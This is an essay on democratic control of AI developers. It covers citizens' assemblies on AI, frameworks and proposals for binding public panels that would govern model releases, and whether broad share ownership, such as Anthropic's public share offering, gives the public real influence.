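
Most of the figures below for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Those for Switzerland come from *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a summary by the EPFL AI Center, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne.

| Process | Who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 randomly selected users in 32 countries | How to deal with bullying in virtual reality | Advice to Meta |
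| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time, meant to be representative | What chatbots should tell users and remember about them | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, picked from nearly 1,000 applicants | How to collect the public's views on AI | Prototypes |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative | Which principles a model should follow | A research model trained on the principles |
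| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents, recruited through 7,000 random addresses | How society should govern AI | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, US, 2026 | 29 or 40 randomly selected residents | How the county should use AI | 35 recommendations |

None of the organisers appears to have promised in advance to do what participants decided. In Meta's 2023 forum, most participants accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users know about it, but Meta was free to ignore their views.

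Anthropic's project had a more direct effect. Participants proposed principles and voted on them online, and Anthropic merged and reworded the results before training a model on them. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to help train a model it released. But the participants had little chance to learn about the subject or discuss it. The Odyssean Institute, which designs deliberative processes, cites vague entries such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that they needed better briefing.

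Neither company went on to share control. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week, but that was a survey of customers. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the model's values and behaviour. A small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts.

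The Swiss and American assemblies were closer to ordinary citizens' assemblies. In Snohomish County, residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. New America counts 40 members, while Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* counts 29, who each worked for about 40 hours. The lower number fits better with New America's total of just over 1,000 hours.

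Some people want such panels to be permanent. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a standing British assembly on AI, although it came from an assembly of stakeholders rather than randomly selected citizens.

### From advice to binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an organisation has handed over. The table applies its six levels to a developer's rules for releasing models.

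| Level | Who controls the release rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | The company asks a panel for advice when it likes, on questions it chooses |
| 2 | A panel writes complete rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a process fixed in advance |
| 3 | The panel's rules bind the company, unless they prove impossible to carry out |
| 4 | A binding panel meets automatically when something specified happens, such as the company finishing a more capable model |
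| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Anthropic's 2023 project and Meta's forums on AI were at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 fairly easily by announcing beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them.

Meta has gone as high as level 4 with its Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts. But the board is made up of prominent experts, and Meta never designed it to represent the public. Meta gave ordinary users only an advisory role.

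A higher level is not always better, because if a panel is unrepresentative or badly informed, making its decision binding makes the mistake harder to correct. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the cost of a panel. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a more capable model must meet before release.

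### Four proposals

A Yale student plan from about 2023 for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA) would let randomly selected people make rules for companies. Its assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. They would meet for two weeks, spend roughly the first week learning, and need a two-thirds majority to pass anything. Experts could speak but not vote. The assembly would confirm a committee of 25, not chosen by lot, to punish companies that broke the rules, and arbitrators would settle disputes.

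Courts in 172 countries can enforce arbitrators' awards, but a company generally has to agree to arbitration first. The students expected companies to join because customers would trust them more, but a company that expected to lose under the rules could stay out. The assembly would also give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as many seats as India, with 1.4 billion.

*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the non-profit One Project, proposes a Global AI Assembly that would not depend on companies' consent. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should be for and which risks are unacceptable. A body of experts would turn those decisions into technical standards, and governments would enforce them, partly through their control over the supply of advanced chips. One Project compares this arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, governments would have to create the assembly,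 and the United States would have to let a mostly foreign panel restrict American companies. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules, but the global assembly would require Americans to accept much more than that.

The law professor Kevin Frazier proposes a more modest plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by AI developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The US government's AI testing centre would assess the candidate constitutions and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

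To sell a model to the federal government, a developer would have to train it on one of the three constitutions. It could refuse and lose those sales, or offer other customers a different model. The council would therefore have a good deal of influence over how some models behave, but none over whether a company trains or releases a dangerous one. The plan also relies heavily on the testing centre, despite its small budget.

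*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) suggested that the United Nations commission a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI, while local assemblies wrote more specific policies. In August 2026 Landemore proposed a faster start, in which AI models would collect the views of hundreds of millions of users within months. People would then test the results in online discussions, which national assemblies and a global one could replace. The final document would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments find embarrassing to violate.

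A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, gave a global assembly a more specific purpose. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if they think someone else will leave. Similarly, AI developers might all prefer to slow down but keep racing because they don't trust one another. The essay argues that evaluators engaged by the developers cannot provide enough reassurance, but that a panel independent of companies and governments could.

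People might well trust a panel's account more than that of a company's own evaluator. But the panel's members could not tell whether someone was secretly training a model in a data centre. They would need inspectors, and the Chinese and American governments would have to let the inspectors in.

### Does knowing more entitle anyone to decide?

The obvious objection to all these plans is that most people know very little about AI. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know much more than others about what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but she has no authority to order him to eat it. Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy".

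He thinks that power over people needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject, and that rule by the knowledgeable lacks one. Even if education improves judgment, educated people may share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than their education does good. This worry is easy to apply to AI developers, whose technical staff come disproportionately from a few universities and employers.

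But a patient who ignores his doctor's advice mainly endangers himself, while a panel that approved a dangerous model could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. Jason Brennan, who wants voters to pass a competence test, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to have an incompetent body impose important decisions on them. A defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence, even if the court selected its members fairly.

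Brennan's argument is a good reason to require competence from whoever decides. It is a weaker reason to let AI developers decide, because their executives know a lot about the models but also gain money and prestige from releasing them. Estlund also thinks fairness is not enough. Tossing a coin between two laws would be perfectly fair, but he wants a procedure that tends to make better decisions than a coin toss.

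Requiring both a panel and a team of experts to approve a release could at least partly satisfy both philosophers. Suppose each wrongly approves 1 in 10 dangerous models and wrongly rejects 1 in 10 safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would approve only 1 in 100 dangerous models, but they would also block 19 in 100 safe ones. In practice their mistakes would not be fully independent, because the panel would learn about the model from experts.

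### Values, diagnosis and emergencies

A panel does not need to do the experts' work. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, distinguishes four tasks:

- Deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept. This suits an assembly, because it needs careful discussion and rarely needs an answer overnight.
- Working out what went wrong in a technical incident. This needs specialists, who may have to work fast with dangerous information.
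- Responding to an emergency. Officials have to act, but an assembly can set limits on their powers beforehand.
- Judging afterwards whether they acted properly. This suits an assembly again.

Company executives already make judgments of the first kind. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right, but knowing how to build a model does not make anyone an authority on how many bad things other people should accept.

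Values and facts are harder to separate in practice. Suppose evaluators think a model will probably help attackers only slightly but has a small chance of helping them enormously. Which of these they put first in their summary depends partly on how cautious they think people should be. A panel that sees only the summary may not realise that the evaluators have already made part of its decision.

### How well panels handle technical subjects

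The evidence on assemblies is fairly encouraging. Organisers have run more than 1,000 worldwide, and DemNext's *New Paper* says a growing body of research finds their recommendations well reasoned. One Project cites a review of 100 studies in which taking part increased people's political knowledge and improved their reasoning. Ordinary people can also produce specific policies on a technical subject. For example, Canadian assemblies on online speech recommended a digital regulator and more transparency about algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

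But a well-reasoned recommendation can still be wrong, and most of this evidence comes from people who promote assemblies. It also provides little information about how assemblies handle subjects on which experts disagree. The French climate convention had an emissions target and decades of climate science to start from, while a panel on advanced AI would have much less settled knowledge to rely on.

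Juries provide a harder test, because their verdicts can be compared with a judge's view of the same case. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal trials. The judges agreed with the juries in roughly three-quarters of them, and disagreement was no more common when the evidence was difficult. Judges make mistakes too, and few criminal trials are as technical as a test of an AI model. Still, the study counts against the idea that untrained people can't cope once the evidence becomes complicated.

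### Who chooses the question and the briefing

Jurors hear from two opposing sides, but a panel on AI might not. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a slanted briefing lowers each person's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%. A larger panel would then be more likely to be wrong, because the briefing has misled most of its members.

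American grand juries, for example, are made up of randomly selected citizens who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone, and they normally hear only from the prosecutor. Federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases in 2010, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Prosecutors avoid bringing weak cases, so this doesn't prove that grand juries would approve any charge, but they still seem to be a weak check on prosecutors.

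A company can also control a panel by choosing its question and setting its rules. The Odyssean Institute complains that OpenAI's 2023 programme assumed that AI systems like OpenAI's should be part of society, and that it looked more like market research than democracy. Frazier recalls that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but too few took part. Facebook had decided that a vote would be binding only if 30% of users voted. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88% of some 670,000 voters opposed Facebook's plans, but around 300 million people had to vote for the result to be binding.

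The four proposals have similar weaknesses. AIRA's staff and managers would help set its agenda. Frazier would have experts from government and industry prepare the council's training, and developers could submit many of the constitutions the council chose from. Landemore's first stage would rely on AI models to summarise what people said. She acknowledges that the models' values can be more extreme than most people's and that a few companies control the models.

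A panel could avoid some of these problems if it chose its own witnesses, heard from critics as well as the company, and had money for an independent test. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of randomly selected citizens has chosen the topics for new assemblies since 2019. Landemore and colleagues similarly want former assembly members to help govern a global assembly.

According to the Odyssean Institute, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that extra participation in AI decisions is expensive and leaves out much of what matters morally, and that making existing government bodies more democratic would do more good. His argument is strongest where a regulator already has real powers, as in the European Union, and weaker where a company decides alone, because there may be no public decision to make more democratic.

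### Secrecy and speed

A panel deciding about a dangerous model might need to see information that would help criminals or competitors, though it could often decide with less of it. To decide whether a model that helps people make a weapon should go on sale, members need to know how much it helps and how sure the evaluators are, but not the instructions for making the weapon. Citizens on grand juries already hear evidence in secret. One Project compares its assembly to a legislature that sets military policy without approving each classified mission.

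Secrecy makes biased briefings harder to detect because outsiders cannot check what the panel heard. Two evaluation teams with full access, one chosen by the panel, could tell members if a summary left out something important. The panel could also publish its reasons later, without the dangerous details.

Citizen panels are too slow mainly when organisers have to start from nothing. Recruiting and briefing a new panel takes months, and a developer might finish another model in that time. One Project says an assembly can produce a policy within weeks, but even that is far too slow during a cyberattack. A standing panel of trained members who can meet at short notice would be faster, but lobbyists would know whom to try to influence.

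### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a developer is training a model that may be much better than its last one at finding flaws in software. Hospitals could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. A law has created a standing panel of 100 people with power at level 4, so the panel must meet whenever a developer plans a model above a certain capability.

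The panel meets before anyone knows how capable the finished model will be. Experts explain what a serious attack on a hospital network would do to patients, and what a delay would cost the hospitals that need better defences. Security firms, patients' groups and the developer each argue for a different limit. The panel then sets these rules:

- If evaluators estimate a chance below 1% that the model will cause such an attack within a year, the developer may release it to everyone.
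- If the estimate is between 1% and 5%, only approved security teams may use it.
- If it is above 5%, the developer may not release it.

When the model is ready, two independent teams test it. One estimates the chance at 2% and the other at 4%. Both estimates are in the middle range, so approved teams get access immediately and the panel has nothing more to decide. If hospitals fix most of the flaws over the next three months and both estimates fall below 1%, everyone else gets access.

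If the teams instead estimate 0.5% and 6%, the panel has to meet again. Its members cannot tell which team is right, but they can decide what happens while the experts disagree. They might require a third test, or limit access until the more worried team changes its mind. Evaluators may be unable to give a meaningful percentage for an attack that has never happened. The panel would then need to set limits on what the model can do, for example that it must not be able to break into a well-defended network without human help.

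| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | The panel | The legislature, by changing the law |
| How dangerous the model is | Two evaluation teams | Nobody, though a new test can revise the estimates |
| What to do if the teams disagree | The panel | A regulator, but only to be stricter |
| Whether to withdraw the model in an emergency | The developer or a regulator | The panel, when it reviews the withdrawal |

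The developer's chief executive could always decide not to release the model, but could not release it more widely than the rules allowed. Under a level 2 arrangement, the chief executive could veto the panel's rules through a process fixed in advance. At level 1, the company could disregard the panel and release the model.

A company could try to create such a panel without a law, but its directors might later abolish it or argue that their legal duties required them to ignore it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are instead building their own organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release. Austin objects that developers will fund it and that no public regulator backs it.

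Voters cannot remove the panel's members, so they would have no influence over its decisions if the legislature could not overrule it.

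## Would broad share ownership give the public a way into control?

Since November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account and about $100 has been able to buy an ordinary share in Anthropic. Supporters of wide ownership hope that if millions of people own AI developers, the companies will have to listen to them. Whether that is realistic depends on what a share gives its holder. It can provide income through dividends and any rise in price. It can also provide a vote and a route to a board seat, for the holder or for someone the holder chooses.

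A company can hand out these three things separately. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public. The table follows the description in Anthropic's filing.

| Class | Main holders | Income | General votes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% in total | A vote on three of seven, which the founders can outvote |
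| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None | None |
| F | The seven founders' joint company | None | 50.1% | Can fill three of seven |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Can fill four of seven |
| E | Staff other than the founders | None | None, except on certain limited matters | A say in some disputes over one seat |

The two share classes that can fill board seats carry no income. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry income but cannot fill board seats, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

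Even at companies with ordinary voting rules, small shareholders would find it hard to put someone on the board. Many large American companies list a shareholder's candidate on the company ballot only if the shareholder has held at least 3% of the stock for three years, and usually no more than 20 shareholders may pool their shares to reach 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion, so a group of 20 would need to hold an average of $1.5 billion each. Anyone else who nominates a director has to pay for a separate campaign.

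### Who owns the developers now

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 980 million shares, or between 5% and 6% of the company. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Individuals therefore got at most about 1% of the company through the offering, while its seven founders own roughly a tenth.

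Investors who missed the offering had to buy on the open market, where the shares first traded at $111.50. By mid-afternoon the shares were at around $95, so someone who had put in $1,000 at the first price was down about $150, while those who had paid $83 were still ahead. Staff could also sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

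Many more people own part of an AI developer without having chosen to. Index funds buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. Their investors therefore already own a little of Alphabet and Meta, and a little of OpenAI through Microsoft, one of its largest owners. Index funds and 401(k) plans, which are American workplace pension accounts, could soon hold Anthropic too (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026).

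Those shares are very unevenly spread. The table uses third-quarter 2025 figures from the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026), *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026) and *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The averages assume about 134 million households.

| American households, by wealth | Shares and mutual funds | Average per household |
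|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $28.3 trillion | About $21 million |
| Next 9% | $20.9 trillion | About $1.7 million |
| Poorest 50% | About $0.6 trillion (1.1% of the total) | About $9,000 |

The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion, nearly half of the top row, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

The table leaves out shares inside 401(k) accounts, which the Federal Reserve counts as pensions. Including them would add more to the holdings of households in the middle than to those at the bottom, and these accounts are also unequally distributed. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth, 0.9% of the total, hold 10.6% of the money in defined contribution pensions such as 401(k)s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026).

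Rising stock prices do not close the gap either. The richest 1% held 31.7% of all American wealth by late 2025, mainly because of three years of stock gains, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

### What $1,000 buys

A person with $1,000 in a company worth $1 trillion owns one billionth of it. Suppose 100 million people each own this much, for a combined 10%, while seven founders own another 10% and 1,000 large investors own the remaining 80%. The voting rule determines how many votes each group has.

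| Rule | Founders | Large investors | All small holders | One small holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A special founders' share has 50.1% | 55% | 40% | 5% | 1 in 2 billion |
| One share, one vote | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1 in 1 billion |
| One person, one vote | Almost none | 0.001% | 99.999% | 1 in 100 million |

Under the first rule, the founders win even if everyone else votes against them, because they hold 50.1% of the votes. At Facebook's 2019 annual meeting, outside shareholders cast about 68% of their votes for replacing Mark Zuckerberg with an independent chair. Zuckerberg held more than half of all the votes, so he kept the job, and he would have kept it even with twice as many small shareholders.

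If each share carried one vote, small shareholders would matter when the others disagreed. If the founders and some large investors had 48% of the votes and the other large investors had 42%, the small shareholders' 10% would decide the result. But the small shareholders would have to vote together, and large investors who agreed among themselves could still ignore them.

Giving each shareholder one vote, however many shares they hold, would put the small holders in charge. Cooperatives work this way, and One Project gives the example of PublicAI, which is building AI infrastructure in Switzerland as a consumer cooperative. But raising money would be difficult, because an investor asked for $10 billion to buy chips might well refuse to invest for the same single vote as someone who put in $1,000. Large holders could also get around the rule by dividing their shares among relatives and employees.

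The First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, used a compromise between the last two rules. It gave large shareholders fewer votes per share than small ones and allowed nobody more than 30 votes. A developer could do the same, though it would probably raise less capital or pay more for it.

None of the three rules gives a vote to someone who owns no shares.

### Who casts the votes

Most small shareholders do not vote. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022), by Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick, examined individual investors' accounts at American companies from 2015 to 2017 and found that these investors voted about 32% of their shares. An even smaller proportion of the investors voted, because those with larger holdings voted more often.

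*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) describes voting by small shareholders as a collective action problem, in which one person's stake is too small to justify the effort of reading the documents. If a better board would raise the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, a person with $1,000 in it would gain $10 whether or not they spent an evening deciding how to vote.

People who own a company's shares through a fund generally can't vote them, because the fund manager does. *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) examines fund managers' voting power. The three largest managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together hold about 22% of a typical S&P 500 company but cast about 29% of the votes, because many other shareholders don't vote. At BlackRock, about 70 people decide how to vote the shares in its index funds.

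Those decisions involve judgment. The three managers all voted the same way on only 31% of about 100 environmental and social proposals at the largest American companies between 2021 and 2023. Vanguard opposed 72% of the proposals and State Street opposed 28%. Two people with nearly identical index funds could therefore have had their shares voted in opposite directions, probably without knowing it.

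Since 2021 the three managers have let some investors direct their own votes, a practice called pass-through voting. Individuals pick from a short list of voting policies rather than voting on each proposal, and if they pick nothing, the manager keeps voting for them. Only 2% of the individual investors who were offered this choice by Vanguard made a selection. Of those, 40% chose to leave the decision with Vanguard, so about 12 of every 1,000 investors offered the choice picked a different policy.

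More reminders might raise that number a little. But Hart and colleagues note that the managers also decide which policies are on the list, and that if many investors did choose, power would pass to the few advisory firms that write the policies. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* considers software that could represent large numbers of investors. This would spare investors the reading, but they might reasonably hesitate to let Claude vote on the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes it.

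### Assemblies of investors

Hart and colleagues would instead ask a small number of investors to do the work properly for the others. Each autumn, a large index fund would draw 150 of its investors by lot and pay them to meet for two weekends. They would choose their topics on the first weekend, and a committee of ten members would then pick the experts. They would spend the second weekend agreeing on guidelines for how the fund should vote. Investors who disliked the result could opt out and direct their own votes.

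A guideline would need 60% support to pass. With a simple majority, a position that 49% of all investors held would win by chance in more than a third of such assemblies. With the 60% threshold, it would win in well under 1% of them.

Hart and colleagues estimate that an assembly that meets in person would cost $1.1 million. Spread across the $1.2 trillion in Vanguard's S&P 500 funds, an investor with $10,000 would pay about one cent a year.

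The lottery is not equal, however, because investors get tickets in proportion to their money. In one example from the article, a million investors have $20,000 each and another million have $10,000 each. The first group gets 100 of the 150 seats and the second gets 50, so each person's chance of a seat is 1 in 10,000 in the first group and 1 in 20,000 in the second. Assembly members have equal votes. Hart and colleagues defend the unequal tickets as consistent with shareholder democracy, and accept that investors are much richer and older than voters. They argue that an assembly would still resemble the public more closely than the experts who now make the decisions do.

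There has been little chance to test this. In early 2024 a Dutch pension fund chose 55 of its members by lot, and over three days in Utrecht they approved 49 proposals for responsible investment. They could only advise the board. The American version would also be advisory at first, but a fund that overruled its assembly would have to give detailed reasons.

Companies can also ignore most shareholder proposals, even ones that win a majority. Hart and colleagues expect companies to comply anyway, because a large fund can vote against directors who refuse. They cite State Street's campaign against boards with few women. BlackRock and Vanguard soon joined the campaign, and 495 American companies subsequently appointed at least one female director.

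That threat would be weak at most of the leading AI developers. Funds cannot remove Zuckerberg's directors at Meta or the trust's directors at Anthropic, however many investors they represent. The threat would be stronger at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where no founder holds most of the votes. These companies sell developers their chips and computing capacity, so an assembly could influence developers indirectly, for instance by asking the companies to supply only customers that accept outside safety tests.

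### Staff as owners

Employees are better placed than most shareholders to use a vote well, because they know what the company is doing and have a reason to follow it closely. But even a majority of the shares does not necessarily give them control. In 1994, staff at United Airlines accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the company, but got only three of the twelve board seats. Relations with management later soured, and in 2002 the airline filed for bankruptcy, which left the shares worthless. The slump in air travel after September 2001 contributed heavily to the bankruptcy, so the case does not show that employee ownership ruins companies.

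Germany gives workers board seats whether or not they own shares. One Project mentions that they hold half the seats. This is true of the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The best evidence on the effects comes from smaller companies, where workers get a third of the seats. A 1994 reform dropped this requirement for new corporations and kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. They found that worker directors had little or no effect on wages, and that companies with them invested more in buildings and equipment.

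So worker directors seem fairly harmless to a business, which answers one common objection, but there is much less reason to think they would speak for the public. When OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in November 2023, many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the deal at risk. They may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but they also had a lot of money at stake. Staff seats would also go to people the company had hired, so unequal access to those jobs would mean unequal access to the seats.

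### Would small owners want what the public wants?

The argument that broad ownership would help starts from how little a small owner has to lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could delay a model for more safety testing, at a cost of 1% of its value. A person with $1,000 in the company would lose $10, while a founder with $21 billion would lose $210 million. Hart and colleagues argue that small investors can be surprisingly public-spirited because the cost to each is negligible, unlike the benefit to the public.

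People who own shares across the whole market have a further reason for caution. Someone with $10,000 in an index fund might have $300 of it in an AI developer. If a reckless release raises the developer's value by 10% but lowers the value of all the other companies by 1%, this person gains $30 on the developer and loses $97 on the rest. However, some economists have found that companies with the same owners compete less aggressively, which can raise prices. Slightly weaker competition might still be welcome to anyone worried about a race between AI developers.

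The economist Milton Friedman accepted that shareholders care about things besides money, but thought a company should ignore this and maximise profit. Shareholders could then give their profits to whatever causes they liked. Hart and colleagues agree with him about charitable donations, but not about harm done by the business itself, since it is usually cheaper not to pollute a river than to clean it up afterwards. Similarly, if an AI model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the shareholders cannot undo the damage by donating their dividends.

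How shareholders would vote is less certain. About two-thirds of the members of the Dutch fund that later held the assembly chose more sustainable investment in a vote that affected their own pensions. But a proposal to share Covid vaccine patents with African countries got only 27.3% of the votes at Pfizer and 24% at Moderna. Fund managers cast many of those votes, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary investors wanted. Managers of American workplace pensions may not be free to ask savers what they want, because the Supreme Court in 2014 described the benefits they must pursue as financial. Legal scholars disagree about how broadly that ruling applies.

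Wide ownership could also lead the public to side with the companies, which its supporters don't intend. Homeowners often oppose new building that might lower the value of their houses. Similarly, if a third of household wealth is in shares and their price depends on AI, people close to retirement may oppose any safety rule that would lower it. A rule that took 20% off a pension would be harder to accept than the $10 loss in the earlier example.

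Any influence that comes from shares goes only to the people who own them. The poorest half of American households own about 1% of shares, and most of the people AI models affect are not American.

### Shares for every citizen

One response is to give everybody shares. Altman proposed something like this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value. The fund would also collect a tax on land, and would distribute both shares and cash to every adult citizen. If nobody sold, citizens would own about 22% of each company after ten years. In a company worth $1 trillion, each American adult's stake would be worth roughly $850.

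Citizens' voting power would depend on which rule in the earlier table applied. If each share carried one vote, citizens would together have 22% of the votes. If a founders' share kept 50.1% of the votes, citizens would have about 11% and could not outvote the founders.

People also sell their shares. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply for cash, while managers and other insiders gained control of most companies. In Czechoslovakia's programme of the same year, millions of people placed about 70% of their voucher points with investment funds, and some fund managers later stripped the companies of their assets. These were poor countries with weak financial law, and a modern scheme could do better, but in both cases ownership began very equal and control was soon concentrated again.

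Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money must go into funds that track an index of mainly American shares. Through these funds, the children will own small stakes in several AI developers, but the fund managers will vote the shares.

Alaska separates income from control even more completely. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend, $1,000 each in 2025, from a fund built on oil revenue. Residents have no shares in the fund to sell and no say in how it votes the shares it holds. One Project cites the fund as proof that such schemes last because people defend them, but in most years since 2016 the state has paid less than its traditional formula would give. For AI, One Project wants the public to hold a "governing share", and thinks the most likely opportunity is a crisis in which a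 developer needs a bailout and has to give up stock in return.

A share grant could keep control widely spread if nobody could sell the shares and each person had one vote. But the vote would then not depend on having invested anything, and a law could give people the same vote without shares. The law could also include people whom a national share grant would leave out, such as a borrower in Nairobi whose bank uses an American model to decide on loans.
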